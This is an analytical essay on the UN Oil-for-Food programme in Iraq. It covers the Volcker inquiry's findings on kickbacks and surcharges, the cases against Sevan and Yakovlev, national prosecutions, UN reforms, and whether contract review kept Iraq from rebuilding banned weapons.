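The Volcker inquiry concluded in 2005 that Iraq had taken about $1.8 billion in illicit payments through the programme, from surcharges on oil and kickbacks on goods. It also found that Benon Sevan had profited from Iraqi oil while running OIP, and that Kofi Annan and his senior staff knew about the kickbacks but never formally reported them to the Security Council. The inquiry had no power to prosecute. American, British, French and Australian authorities later acted against some of the people and companies involved, but most of the companies the inquiry listed never faced a case.

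### An inquiry without subpoenas

Allegations of corruption multiplied after the 2003 invasion, and in April 2004 Annan appointed a three-member committee led by Paul Volcker to investigate them. The other members were Richard Goldstone, a South African judge who had been chief prosecutor of the UN tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, and Mark Pieth, a Swiss law professor who led international work against business bribery. On 21 April the Security Council unanimously welcomed the committee in Resolution 1538 and called on all governments to cooperate with it.

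Volcker's committee had to determine whether the UN had mismanaged the programme, whether UN officials had been corrupt, and whether contractors had been. It concluded that all three were true. Its staff of more than 75 investigators, lawyers and accountants from 28 countries conducted over 1,100 interviews and collected more than twelve million pages of documents. The work cost about $35 million, which the UN paid from Iraqi oil money.

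Early critics doubted that the Volcker inquiry would achieve much. In *The Volcker Oil-for-Food Commission*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, called it a "toothless paper tiger" because it could not subpoena witnesses or punish anyone who refused to help. The foundation also thought the UN could easily manipulate the inquiry, which was a reasonable worry because Annan had appointed the people who were to judge him.

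Annan ordered UN staff to cooperate and threatened to discipline those who did not, but he could not discipline people who had left. Denis Halliday, a former head of the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq, would talk only if the inquiry published his own statement about the programme. Governments decided for themselves how much to help. According to Volcker and colleagues, the new Iraqi government helped most, despite the violence in the country, and France and Britain granted the inquiry's requests promptly. Russia and China allowed interviews with many officials but supplied no documents and did not make their state-owned companies available. The US State Department provided witnesses and papers but refused to help investigate smuggling. The US Justice Department did not cooperate, although the Manhattan district attorney did.

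As a result, the inquiry had the least access to some of the most important companies. Russian firms had been the biggest buyers and suppliers, and investigators had to reconstruct their payments mainly from Iraqi and bank records.

### How the inquiry counted the payments

The vast majority of the inquiry's documents came from the UN's own archives. Investigators also copied the computers of scores of UN employees, and this material showed what officials had known and when. Iraqi ministries had recorded what companies owed and paid. Records from about thirty financial institutions in seven countries showed whether the money had moved, and to whom.

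The inquiry could nearly count the oil surcharges from SOMO's records, but it had to estimate part of the kickback total because it had records from only some of the ministries. Suppliers usually disguised kickbacks as transport or service fees and raised their prices to cover the cost, so the escrow account ended up paying for them. To estimate them, the inquiry combined the ministry records with the sums Iraq had spent on imports and the fees it was demanding at the time. A $1 million contract signed when Iraq was demanding a 10 percent fee would presumably add about $100,000 to the total, even if no receipt survived.

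In September 2005, near the end of its work, the inquiry put service fees at $1.06 billion. Seven weeks later it lowered the figure to $1.02 billion. It kept transport fees at $530 million and did not change the surcharge total.

The Independent Inquiry Committee published tables of individual contracts with its final report. It reported that surcharges were paid on contracts held by 139 of the 248 oil buyers, and kickbacks on contracts held by 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that sold goods to the Iraqi government. It warned that a company named in the tables had not necessarily made or known of the payment, because an agent or a later buyer of the oil could have made it.

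Before publication, a staff member who had not worked on a passage checked each factual statement in it against the sources. People and companies that had given interviews received notice of any adverse finding and could submit evidence or ask for a meeting. Those that had refused an interview might also receive notice but could not see the evidence. The final report prints 39 replies from oil traders, suppliers and alleged beneficiaries. Time's *Saddam & Co* reported that most of the accused companies denied the charge.

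The procedure worked best for the companies the inquiry had studied closely. The inquiry published detailed accounts of about two dozen suppliers, including Siemens, DaimlerChrysler and Volvo. For most of the other 2,200 or so, the published evidence was an entry in a table. Such an entry was enough to justify further investigation, but it did not show that the company had knowingly paid Saddam Hussein's government.

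### The case against Sevan

The case against Sevan combined Iraqi, UN and bank records. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Third Interim Report* (2005) describes how Iraq allocated oil to Sevan and how he directed it to African Middle East Petroleum, a small trading firm in Geneva. Between 1998 and 2001 the firm bought about 7.3 million barrels and made some $1.5 million by reselling them. It sent $579,669 to a Swiss account controlled by Fred Nadler, a director of the firm and a close friend of Sevan. Nadler withdrew $432,983 in cash. From December 1998 to January 2002, Sevan and his wife deposited $147,184 in cash in their New York accounts.

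The dates of cash withdrawals from Nadler's account often matched those of Sevan's travel and deposits. On 29 March 2000, for example, Sevan arrived in Geneva and $18,000 in cash was withdrawn from Nadler's account. Sevan returned to New York on 1 April, ordered $20,254 of shares on 6 April, and deposited $9,000 in cash on the 7th and $8,000 on the 11th. He said an aunt in Cyprus had given him $160,000 over several years, but she was a retired state employee of modest means.

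The evidence that Nadler passed the cash to Sevan was circumstantial. The inquiry required only "reasonable sufficiency" of evidence, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Still, matching withdrawals and deposits over three years are hard to explain as coincidence, and gifts from Sevan's aunt are not a convincing alternative explanation.

According to CBS News, US prosecutors charged Sevan and Nadler with bribery and conspiracy to commit wire fraud in January 2007, and Sevan's lawyer called him a "scapegoat" and pointed out that the indictment did not accuse him of acting against the programme's interests. This argument has some force, because many other UN officials and Council members with no money at stake had joined Sevan in pressing for more oil spare parts and fewer holds, as Iraq wanted. His silence about kickbacks is much harder to defend. The US extradition treaty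 did not oblige Cyprus to hand over its own citizens, and Sevan died there in October 2026 without standing trial.

The other corrupt official was Alexander Yakovlev, who worked in UN procurement. In 1996 he passed confidential information about the bidding for the programme's oil inspection contract to a friend, who used it to seek a bribe from SGS, a Swiss inspection company. The inquiry had no evidence that SGS paid, but it found that other UN contractors had sent more than $950,000 to an offshore account of Yakovlev's.

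The UN had taken Yakovlev's case to federal prosecutors more than a month before the report came out, and Annan lifted his immunity, according to UN News' *Acting on new Oil-for-Food report, Annan lifts official's immunity, pledges further steps*. Yakovlev pleaded guilty to wire fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. The Washington Times (2005) described him as the first UN official indicted in the scandal.

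### What Annan and his deputies knew

Volcker and his colleagues thought the UN's management failures went well beyond individual dishonesty. OIP had written evidence of kickbacks that included company names, contract numbers, bank accounts and amounts. The head of one OIP division collected detailed information in December 2000, and the chief customs expert documented the scheme more clearly in October 2001. Sevan withheld this evidence from the 661 Committee, and there is no sign that he gave the details to Annan or Louise Fréchette, the deputy secretary-general who was supposed to supervise him.

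Annan nevertheless knew by February 2001 that Iraq was taking kickbacks, and Fréchette knew by March. Annan signed regular reports to the Security Council on the programme, but none mentioned kickbacks. He told Volcker's inquiry that he had raised the allegations informally with Council members and, looking back, should have reported them in detail.

Nobody in the UN's top leadership accepted responsibility for Sevan. Annan said Sevan "worked" for the 661 Committee, although Annan had appointed him and could dismiss him. Fréchette said she had supervised the programme only in theory. She had assumed all was well because member states had not complained, but later conceded she should have asked more questions. The inquiry concluded that Annan's management "fell short" of the standards the UN should meet.

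The Volcker inquiry made no formal findings about the Security Council, perhaps because its terms of reference concentrated on UN personnel and contractors. But its report severely criticized the Council for leaving Iraq too much initiative and keeping operational control in a committee of diplomats, so that neither the Council nor the Secretariat was clearly in charge.

Volcker (2005), in *Briefing by Paul A. Volcker*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the corruption could not have been nearly so widespread if the UN had managed the programme with more discipline. He was probably right about the kickbacks, since OIP had evidence of them that it did not report. But better reporting would not have guaranteed action, because the 661 Committee could deadlock, as it had for a long time over oil surcharges.

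### Kojo Annan and the Cotecna contract

Public attention focused on the Secretary-General's son, Kojo Annan, who was a consultant to Cotecna when it won the contract in late 1998 to inspect goods entering Iraq. In March 2005 the inquiry reported that the evidence was "not reasonably sufficient" to show that Kofi Annan had known Cotecna was bidding. It found no credible evidence that he had influenced the choice of contractor.

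Cotecna then disclosed a December 1998 message in which one of its vice-presidents, Michael Wilson, described "brief discussions" about the bid with Kofi Annan and his entourage in Paris and wrote that the company could count on their support. Wilson later denied writing the message. The inquiry considered it authentic, but witnesses did not support its account of the meeting, and investigators suspected that he might have invented that account to impress his superiors. Telephone records showed that Kojo Annan had called the UN procurement department that autumn, although he had told the inquiry that he had nothing to do with the bid. The inquiry kept to its original conclusion about his father.

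Two investigators, Robert Parton and Miranda Duncan, resigned in April 2005. According to *Subpoena Power*, an opinion article in The New York Sun, they had drafted parts of the March report and had rejected in those drafts Kofi Annan's claim that he had not known of Cotecna's plans. The article said that accepting the published conclusion required "a leap of faith".

The resignations show that people who knew the evidence well disagreed about what it proved. Annan called the March report an exoneration, which was also too strong. The inquiry had found the evidence against him insufficient, but criticised him for not investigating properly when the press reported his son's job in January 1999. An independent investigation at that point, just as Cotecna was starting work, could have questioned everyone while memories were fresh.

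Annan dismissed one official, Joseph Stephanides, after the inquiry criticised his part in choosing an inspection company in 1996. A UN disciplinary panel disagreed with the decision, and Annan reduced the penalty to a written censure.

### Prosecutions and settlements

National authorities had powers that the inquiry lacked, but they had to apply their own laws. The table lists some of the main outcomes.

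| Year | Country | Person or company | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | United States | Tongsun Park, lobbyist | Five years in prison |
| 2007 | United States | Oscar Wyatt, oil trader | A year and a day in prison, $11 million forfeited |
| 2007 | United States | Chevron | $30 million settlement |
| 2007 | United States | Vitol | Guilty plea, $17.5 million |
| 2009 | United Kingdom | Mabey & Johnson, bridge builder | £6.6 million, including for bribery elsewhere |
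| 2010 | United Kingdom | Weir Group, pump maker | £3 million fine, £13.9 million confiscated |
| 2013 | United States | Weatherford, oil services | About $153 million, including for bribery elsewhere |
| 2016 | France | Total | €750,000 fine |
| 2016 | France | Vitol | €300,000 fine |
| 2017 | Australia | Trevor Flugge, former AWB chairman | A$50,000 penalty, five-year ban as a director |

American prosecutors brought the most far-reaching cases. Samir Vincent, an Iraqi-American businessman, pleaded guilty in January 2005 to acting as an unregistered agent for Iraq. According to National Review (2007), a jury convicted Tongsun Park of conspiring to try to bribe UN officials so that the programme would favour Iraq. His offence dated from before the first oil sale, when Boutros Boutros-Ghali was Secretary-General. The Volcker inquiry did not find that Boutros-Ghali had taken or agreed to take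 any money.

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main US law against bribery abroad, forbids bribes to foreign officials, but the surcharges and kickbacks went to the Iraqi government itself. US authorities therefore often charged companies with fraud or with disguising the payments in their accounts. Chevron settled accusations that it should have known its suppliers were passing surcharges on to Iraq. Weatherford's agreement with prosecutors covered payments to the Iraqi government that its employees had authorised, according to Mondaq's *Weatherford Settlements*. It also covered unrelated misconduct, so most of the $153 million cannot be counted as a penalty for abusing the programme.

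In Britain, a court confiscated the profit Weir had made from its Iraqi contracts, which was several times what the company had paid in kickbacks. Two former directors of Mabey & Johnson went to prison in 2011.

The French cases moved slowly. Jean-Bernard Mérimée, a former French ambassador to the UN, admitted in 2005 to taking bribes in connection with the programme. A Paris court acquitted Total and all the other defendants in 2013. The appeal court convicted Total in 2016, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2018, fifteen years after the programme had closed. The fine was negligible for Total, one of the world's largest oil companies.

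### Australia's Cole inquiry

AWB, which held Australia's monopoly on wheat exports, was the largest single source of kickbacks. It paid about $222 million, roughly a seventh of the total, to Alia, a Jordanian transport company that the Volcker inquiry classed as an Iraqi front. AWB maintained that it had believed the payments were genuine transport charges.

Australia appointed Terence Cole, a former judge, in November 2005 to find out whether any Australian had broken the law. He had a royal commission's powers to compel witnesses to testify and companies to produce documents. A year later he reported that AWB had known the money was going to the Iraqi government and had concealed this from the UN and from Australian officials. He recommended that the authorities consider prosecuting twelve people, but found no evidence that Australian ministers or officials had acted unlawfully.

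Cole could establish what AWB knew because he could compel it to produce its files. But police dropped their investigation in 2009, and nobody faced criminal charges. The corporate regulator instead sued six former directors and managers in civil court. AWB's former chief executive, Andrew Lindberg, accepted a A$100,000 penalty and a temporary ban from managing companies, while the case against another manager failed. The company suffered more than its executives, since Parliament ended its export monopoly in 2008.

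### The companies that faced nothing

Nearly 2,400 buyers and suppliers had contracts that involved illicit payments, and only a small minority of them appear to have ended up in court or paid a settlement. Time reported that Russian, French and Chinese companies had made most of the illegal payments. Russia and China refused the inquiry's requests for documents, and neither is widely known to have prosecuted its own companies over the payments.

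Some companies had a good defence, because prosecutors would have had to prove that a company knew what its agent was doing, and many firms had dealt with Iraq only through middlemen. Some countries had only recently made it a crime to bribe foreign officials. Even where the evidence was strong, a company's risk of punishment depended heavily on where it was based or did business. A supplier listed in New York was subject to American regulators, while a competitor that had paid the same kind of kickback might face no enforcement.

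### Reform at the UN

The inquiry recommended four changes at the UN. The Security Council should define a programme's purpose and leave its execution to the Secretariat. A chief operating officer, nominated by the Council and approved by the General Assembly, should take charge of administration. An independent board should oversee auditors and investigators. UN agencies working on the same programme should agree on common accounting rules. Volcker and his colleagues also asked the agencies to return up to $50 million in excess payments for work after the invasion.

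The need for stronger auditing was clear. The UN's external auditors had spent about $1 million on the programme, roughly $110,000 per audit, without detecting any fraud or corruption. Internal investigators relied on funding from the managers they were meant to investigate, and Sevan had refused their requests for more funding.

Some changes began before the inquiry finished. Fraud Intelligence's *UN oil for food* reported that the UN was introducing rules to protect whistleblowers, an ethics office, and financial disclosure forms for senior officials. The ethics office opened in January 2006. That year the UN set up a procurement task force, which found fraud or corruption affecting contracts worth more than $600 million. The task force closed at the end of 2008, when its mandate expired.

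Member states did much less on the larger proposals. They did not create a chief operating officer with a mandate from the Council and the Assembly. They set up an independent audit committee, which began work in 2008, but it only advises the General Assembly, whereas the inquiry had wanted it to direct auditors and investigators.

Later evaluations found that old weaknesses remained. In 2006 GAO reported that the UN's internal auditors still depended on the programmes they audited for part of their funding, the same arrangement that had let Sevan turn investigators down. In 2011 GAO noted progress on the auditors' independence but called for more. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit reviewed whistleblower policies across the UN system in 2018 and found that none met all its criteria for good practice. The UN had therefore adopted the new offices and rules more readily than it had made its auditors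 independent of managers.

### The money Iraq did not get back

The inquiry gave prosecutors names, contract numbers and payment records that might otherwise have taken them years to assemble. It could do much less for Iraqis, who had paid for the kickbacks through inflated prices. Volcker told the Senate subcommittee that the scheme had left the new Iraqi government with less money. Vitol's guilty plea included $13 million in restitution for the Iraqi people, but most of the fines and settlements went to the governments that brought the cases.

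Iraq tried to recover the rest itself by suing dozens of companies in New York in 2008, along with BNP Paribas, the bank that had held the escrow account. Its case relied heavily on the inquiry's findings. The court dismissed the case in 2013, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2014. The judges held that Iraq could not claim damages for a fraud in which its own government had taken part, even though that government had fallen in 2003.

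## Did the trade controls stop Iraq from rebuilding its weapons?

Iraq did not rebuild its nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the trade controls were one reason. But the controls did not stop it from importing missile engines, jet engines and military computers. Contract review by the 661 Committee probably had only a small effect, because Iraq had given up its banned weapons before the first goods arrived under the Oil-for-Food programme and later bought most of its military goods through channels the committee did not control.

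### How the Iraq Survey Group worked

The main evidence comes from the Iraq Survey Group (ISG, 2004), a team of American, British and Australian soldiers and intelligence analysts that searched Iraq after the invasion. Its first head, David Kay, resigned in January 2004, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, replaced him and completed the main report that September. He said that the conclusions were his own judgement, not an agreed view of the US intelligence agencies, and that the agencies had not tried to steer them. According to PBS (2004), Duelfer had expected the team to find more weapons than it did, which makes the negative result more convincing.

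Iraq had too many conventional shells and bombs for the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) to examine them all, so its teams searched the places most likely to hold chemical weapons, including 11 major depots. They found no chemical weapons activity at Musayyib, the depot that analysts had suspected most before the war. Looters or the regime had already stripped many of the intelligence service's laboratories. An explosion at a site under inspection killed two ISG members, and a suicide car bomb killed two more. The ISG stopped site visits in November 2004 because of the danger.

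Analysts also checked what former officials told them against captured contracts, technical papers and the records of the state oil company, SOMO. When they showed Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan a document about his role in allocating oil contracts, he gave them details of corruption in the Oil-for-Food programme. But Saddam Hussein gave many orders verbally or let his ministers guess what he wanted. Duelfer therefore argued that the lack of a written order to keep or revive a weapons programme was not evidence either way. He may have been right, but this reasoning also makes his conclusions about Saddam's intentions hard to disprove.

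*Regime Strategic Intent*, the chapter on Saddam's aims in the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) report, describes how analysts questioned detained ministers and security chiefs at length and gave some of them written "homework". Saddam's interrogator planned his questions around what the ISG wanted to find out. Many detainees feared prosecution, so they repeated what their questioners already knew or blamed people who had died or fled. The ISG could speak to only a few senior officials about the arms industry.

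### What the ISG found

Saddam ended the nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and Iraq's ability to restart it declined steadily after that. The Iraq Survey Group found no concerted attempt to revive it, although the government kept its nuclear scientists in related jobs, stopped them from leaving the country and raised their pay in the late 1990s.

The ISG judged that Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and found no credible sign that it made any more. Its teams found only a small number of old, abandoned munitions. Iraq could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months of deciding to do so. A former Iraqi expert said that nerve agent would have taken up to two years and required imported phosphorus chemicals. The ISG had no credible evidence that Iraq tried to buy these chemicals in large quantities.

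Iraq kept its biological programme for longer, and greatly expanded Al Hakam, its anthrax plant, between 1992 and 1994. It abandoned the programme in late 1995, when its economy was at its lowest point, and UNSCOM had the plant demolished in 1996. Iraq could still have restarted a basic programme within weeks or months, but the ISG found no indication that it was trying to.

Missiles were the main exception. The UN allowed Iraq missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, which let it keep its engineers and factories busy. Work sped up once Oil-for-Food money began to arrive, and purchases grew after the inspectors left in 1998. This work produced the Al Samoud II, whose range exceeded the limit by about 30 kilometres. Iraqi engineers also had plans for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres and a cruise missile with a range of 1,000 kilometres, but none reached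 production.

The ISG concluded that Saddam meant to restore some of these capabilities once sanctions ended, with an emphasis on missiles and chemical weapons. He had no written plan and no group of officials working on one. Duelfer called the evidence "fragmentary and circumstantial", in a passage quoted by Penketh, a journalist who covered the report.

### How Iraq bought military goods

The Military Industrialization Commission (MIC), which ran Iraq's state arms factories, was in disarray in the early 1990s. Its budget then grew more than fortyfold, from 15.5 billion dinars in 1996 to 700 billion in 2002 (about $360 million at the market exchange rate). Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who took over the MIC in 1997, told the Iraq Survey Group that the number of university teachers working for it on contract rose from a handful that year to 3,300 in 2002.

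A purchase usually began when one of the MIC's factories asked for bids. A committee of seven chose the winner, and one of the MIC's trading companies arranged the deal. The most important of these companies was Al-Basha'ir, founded in 1991 and run in its later years by a former intelligence officer. It traded in food, building materials and generators as cover, and prepared two sets of papers for its illegal purchases. One set described spare parts for tanks as air-conditioning systems. ARMOS, a joint venture with a Russian partner set up in 1998, did about a twentieth as much business as Al-Basha'ir and specialised in Russian suppliers.

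Goods often travelled through Syria, where the defence ministry supplied certificates naming itself as the buyer. SES International, a Syrian company owned by a relative of the president, moved many of the shipments on to Iraq. It charged 10 percent of the contract price for missile technology from Belarus. The ISG identified more than 230 front companies in all, many of which Iraq used only once.

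The number of countries involved grew as Iraq's income recovered. The ISG found that companies or other organisations in three countries, Romania, Ukraine and Jordan, took part in illicit military trade with Iraq up to 1996. Organisations in another seven countries, including Syria, China, France and Bulgaria, had joined by 1998. Those in eight more, including Russia, Poland, Belarus and North Korea, followed by 2003. Some governments, including those of Syria and Belarus, supported the trade. The ISG found no evidence that the Chinese government did.

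These counts overstate what Iraq received because they include failed negotiations. Ukraine's president approved the sale of four Kolchuga air-defence radars, worth $100 million, but nobody found any in Iraq. North Korea reportedly completed 15 percent of one set of missile contracts and backed away from others.

### Approved contracts, trade protocols and smuggling

Iraq obtained military and dual-use goods in three ways. Some came through UN-approved contracts. Others came under trade protocols, agreements with Jordan, Syria, Turkey and Egypt that let Iraq trade oil for goods and cash outside the escrow account. Iraq smuggled in the rest with false papers, often paying with money from the protocols. The examples in the table come from the ISG's findings, except for the vehicles, which the Volcker inquiry described, and the tubes.

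| Goods | Supplier | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorries and other vehicles | Various | Approved contracts signed by civilian ministries | Delivered |
| Machine tools | Bulgaria | Syrian protocol | Imported |
| At least 380 missile engines | Poland, possibly Russia or Belarus | Smuggled by front companies | Delivered |
| 10 to 20 gyroscopes for missile guidance | China | Bought by an intelligence officer at Iraq's embassy | Bought |
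| Overhauled engines for MiG-21 fighters | Bosnia | Smuggled by front companies | 45 delivered by May 2000 |
| 530 military computers | South Korea | Bought through another company | More than 80 percent delivered |
| 175 anti-tank missiles | Bulgaria | Al-Basha'ir and SES | Due in March 2003, delivery unclear |
| Aluminium tubes | – | Smuggled | Intercepted |

The protocols weakened the committee's control over Iraq's imports. In 2001, Iraq bought the machine tools through Syria without asking the committee. Some of the tools were computer-controlled or could be adapted for computer control, and the Goods Review List later covered such equipment.

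The goods Iraq bought in most protocol purchases are unknown. SOMO's records list $1.2 billion of contracts with Syrian companies between 2000 and 2003, including the buyer and the company but not the goods. The MIC, the defence ministry and the presidential office accounted for $284 million of this, or 24 percent. The true military share was higher, because other ministries also bought for the military under their own names.

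Approved contracts could also hide forbidden goods. Russian officials offered in early 2003 to send military equipment and experts under cover of programme contracts. A Chinese company may have supplied telephone switches with more capabilities than the UN had approved. Reviewing the contract would not have revealed such a substitution, so someone had to inspect the goods when they arrived.

UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, the inspectors' own history of Iraq's weapons programmes, largely agrees with the ISG. From 1996 to 1998, while inspectors could check imports on the ground, they found no evidence that Iraq tried to use declared goods for banned weapons, but they noticed that some factories had obtained dual-use items without declaring them. Iraq said these items came from the "local market", meaning private traders. Such traders dominated Iraq's foreign buying after the inspectors left. Between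 1999 and 2002 Iraq bought dual-use chemical and biological goods, some of them outside the UN's procedures, but UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq used them for weapons. Iraq later declared most of the goods it had bought outside the procedures.

Neither UNMOVIC nor the ISG found new chemical or biological weapons. UNMOVIC drew heavily on Iraq's 2002 declaration, which might have been incomplete, but the ISG had access to captured documents and detainees.

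### The missile engines and the aluminium tubes

The engines came from the Volga, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile also known as the SA-2, and each Al Samoud II used one. ARMOS signed a contract with a Polish company, but Iraq's intelligence service controlled the deal. A relative of Saddam's who was studying for a mathematics doctorate in Poland apparently helped. About 250 engines came from a stock of old missiles in Poland. UNMOVIC and the ISG both put total imports at at least 380. The ISG thought this was more than Iraq immediately needed for the Al Samoud II, and that Iraq might have planned to cluster the engines in longer-range missiles.

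The 661 Committee could not have stopped the Al Samoud II missile's engines by putting contracts on hold, because Iraq bought them outside the Oil-for-Food programme. UN weapons inspectors returned in November 2002, and in February 2003 their agency, UNMOVIC, ruled that the missile was illegal. Iraq began destroying the missiles in March, but the inspectors had to leave before it finished.

Intelligence and interception, rather than contract review, stopped the aluminium tubes from reaching Iraq. The US government said before the war that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but the IAEA rejected this explanation. The ISG later concluded that Iraq's production of 81-millimetre artillery rockets best explained its interest in such tubes. Stopping them therefore enforced the arms embargo but probably did not delay a nuclear weapon.

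Interception did not catch every attempt of this kind. The British government reported in September 2002 that Iraq had failed to buy a production line for magnets, which can be used in centrifuges. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) found a $4.6 million contract, under negotiation in October 2001, for a Romanian company to supply equipment linked to such a line. The ISG had no evidence that Iraq used the magnets to make centrifuges.

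### The case that sanctions worked

Lopez and Cortright (2004), two American scholars of sanctions, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that sanctions had contained Iraq and that the US government had failed to notice. They wrote that Iraq resisted long-term monitoring of its factories for two years, then accepted it in November 1993 in the hope of getting sanctions lifted. In 1995 Ekeus and Duelfer warned Iraqi officials that sanctions would last longer unless they disclosed their work on VX, a nerve agent. Ekeus later said that sanctions had sustained his operation for almost all of its existence.

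Lopez and Cortright also argued that Saddam no longer had the money to rebuild his forces. By US government estimates, Iraqi military spending fell from more than $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. By 1998 Iraq had imported $47 billion less in arms than it would have at its 1980s pace. Lopez and Cortright thought most of Iraq's illegal income went to the existing army, the security services, palaces and bribes.

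Finally, they pointed to goods that never arrived or that Iraq could not use. A multinational naval force searched more than 12,000 vessels over ten years. In August 1995, after a tip from Israel, US officials stopped 115 missile gyroscopes in Jordan. A month later UNSCOM recovered another shipment from the Tigris, where Iraqi officials had dumped it.

The argument about inspections is the strongest, because the Iraq Survey Group also found that ending sanctions was Saddam's main goal from 1991 onwards. The arms figure is less reliable evidence, since Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and would have bought fewer weapons afterwards anyway. Still, Iraq could no longer spend its oil revenue freely, so it clearly had much less money for its army.

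The claim that the embargo kept out critical goods fits the evidence on nuclear equipment much better than the evidence on missiles. Lopez and Cortright acknowledged that smuggling was inevitable, but called the effort to stop weapons technology "highly effective". Their article appeared in the summer of 2004, before the ISG released its full account of the engines, gyroscopes and front companies.

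Cortright and Lopez had also changed their view of sanctions. *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq*, their 1999 article in the *Los Angeles Times*, said that the sanctions had achieved what they could and that the harm now far outweighed the gains. The two positions are compatible if the later one defends the narrower sanctions of 2002. But Iraq spent the years between the two articles rebuilding its missile industry, which suggests that in 1999 they underestimated what the remaining controls had to prevent.

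### The case that the controls were failing

Dobbins (2004), in *'Oil for Food' Worked*, credited the programme with feeding Iraqis and keeping Saddam from rebuilding his military threat. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), by contrast, called the programme a "key turning point" that rescued the regime from economic decline and gave it new ways to earn money illegally.

*Iraq Economic Data (1989-2003)*, an annex to the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) report, estimates that Iraq's output fell from about $38 billion in 1989 to $10.6 billion in 1996, then recovered to $33 billion in 2000. The Oil-for-Food programme paid for food and medicine, which left the regime freer to spend its illicit income on arms. The ISG put that income at $10.9 billion between 1990 and 2003, and judged that Saddam could afford costly procurement programmes by 2000. It also judged that Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in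 practice by the end of 1999.

The programme probably made Saddam richer than he had been under the complete embargo of the early 1990s, but poorer than he would have been without any controls. The embargo was already losing support in 1995, when the United States proposed the programme partly to save it. If the embargo had collapsed, Iraq would have controlled all its oil revenue, including the $64.2 billion that went through escrow.

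Lopez and Cortright disagree with the ISG most about how long the controls would have lasted. They thought that the 2002 reforms had restored the Security Council's unity and that the embargo could have continued indefinitely. They also proposed measures to stop the smuggling, such as closing the pipeline between Iraq and Syria. But the Council had not included such measures when it adopted the Goods Review List, and its unity weakened in December 2002, when Russia and Syria abstained in the vote to tighten the list. The war began before it became clear how long the controls would last.

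### Why Iraq had no banned weapons

Contract review could have helped to stop Iraq from restarting its weapons programmes, but it did not end them. Iraq gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 1991 and its biological programme by 1996, before the first food under Oil-for-Food arrived in March 1997.

The destruction of the early 1990s made rebuilding much harder. Bombing wrecked many plants, and UNSCOM disposed of 480,000 litres of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tons of the chemicals used to make it. The embargo then kept out replacements. The ISG found that spare parts became scarce and expensive, staff could not train abroad and foreign technical help almost disappeared. The loss of oil revenue limited what Iraq could buy even from willing sellers.

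These obstacles probably mattered most for nuclear weapons, which need large plants, rare equipment and years of work. They can't explain why Iraq made no mustard gas or simple biological weapons between 1999 and 2002, since the ISG estimated that it could have made either within months. Iraq had growing funds, a smuggling network and no inspectors in the country, and it used these advantages to buy missile parts and conventional arms.

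Saddam's own choices best explain that period. He wanted to end sanctions first, and the discovery of a new programme would have ruined his chances. Fear of discovery had already led him to destroy his weapons in the 1990s, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*. He still let his generals believe that Iraq had something in reserve. Many were shocked when he told them in December 2002 that it had no such weapons, according to the Iraq Survey Group.

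Saddam Hussein's decision not to rebuild Iraq's weapons was largely a response to sanctions and inspections, so it is consistent with the view that sanctions worked. But it suggests that they worked mainly by giving him a reason to hold back. Refusing him particular goods seems to have mattered less.

### What contract review added

The committee stopped goods with possible military uses, including oil-well detonators, pesticides containing proscribed chemicals, corrosion-resistant pumps, telecommunications equipment and heavy vehicles. Several of these holds probably made little difference to Iraq's forces. Iraq already made its own conventional munitions, and the regime obtained lorries for the army through civilian ministries whose contracts the committee had approved. When the committee blocked telephone equipment, Iraq paid Chinese companies to install switches and fibre-optic cable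 around Baghdad without UN permission, and some of this equipment connected military command posts.

Holds most plausibly mattered for chemical plant equipment. The ISG found that Iraq's chemical industry had not regained its pre-1991 technical level, and that engineers were making do with substitutes for equipment they could not import. Better pumps and reactors would have shortened the time Iraq needed to make chemical weapons, if Saddam had decided to make them. They would also have helped refineries and water plants, so each refusal also hurt civilians.

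The history of the biological programme also supports some review of civilian imports. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq bought special equipment for its chemical weapons but took most of its biological production equipment from other facilities that had acquired it for legitimate purposes. A fermenter sold in good faith to a civilian laboratory could therefore end up making anthrax. This was a good reason to keep track of each fermenter, though it did not justify delaying infant vaccines.

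The absence of weapons in 2003 does not show that the holds were necessary. If Saddam was waiting for sanctions to end, as the ISG concluded, Iraq would have had no chemical or biological weapons in 2003 even if the committee had released every contract in 2001. To show that a hold mattered, an investigator would need to identify a contract for goods that would have gone into a weapons programme and that Iraq could not easily have replaced. UNMOVIC's history and the ISG's key findings identify no such contract.

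Between 1999 and 2002, Iraq bought dual-use goods outside the UN's procedures, so the committee had no chance to stop them. Inspectors found no sign that Iraq turned these goods into chemical or biological weapons. This is only a rough test of whether the controls mattered, because Iraq may have avoided the most dangerous items for fear of being caught. The review may also have discouraged Iraq from applying to buy such items, which the committee's files would not show.

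Contract records also helped inspectors uncover weapons work, even when no contract was refused. In the early 1990s inspectors traced the original packaging of biological growth medium to its supplier, which told them how much it had sold to Iraq. They used the figures to press Iraq until it admitted to its biological weapons programme in 1995. The 1051 list, with its advance notices and later checks, worked on the same principle.

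UNMOVIC concluded that national export controls, advance notice of shipments and inspections in Iraq could give enough confidence only when used together. As an inspection agency, it had an interest in saying so, but the evidence supports its conclusion. From 1999 to 2002, supplier governments kept sending their notices, but nobody was in Iraq to check the goods. Many of the American and British holds on contracts were meant to make up for this. A hold could keep a doubtful pump out of a water plant without showing what Iraq was doing with the pumps it already had.

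## How are exports of AI chips licensed now, and what would an agreement add?

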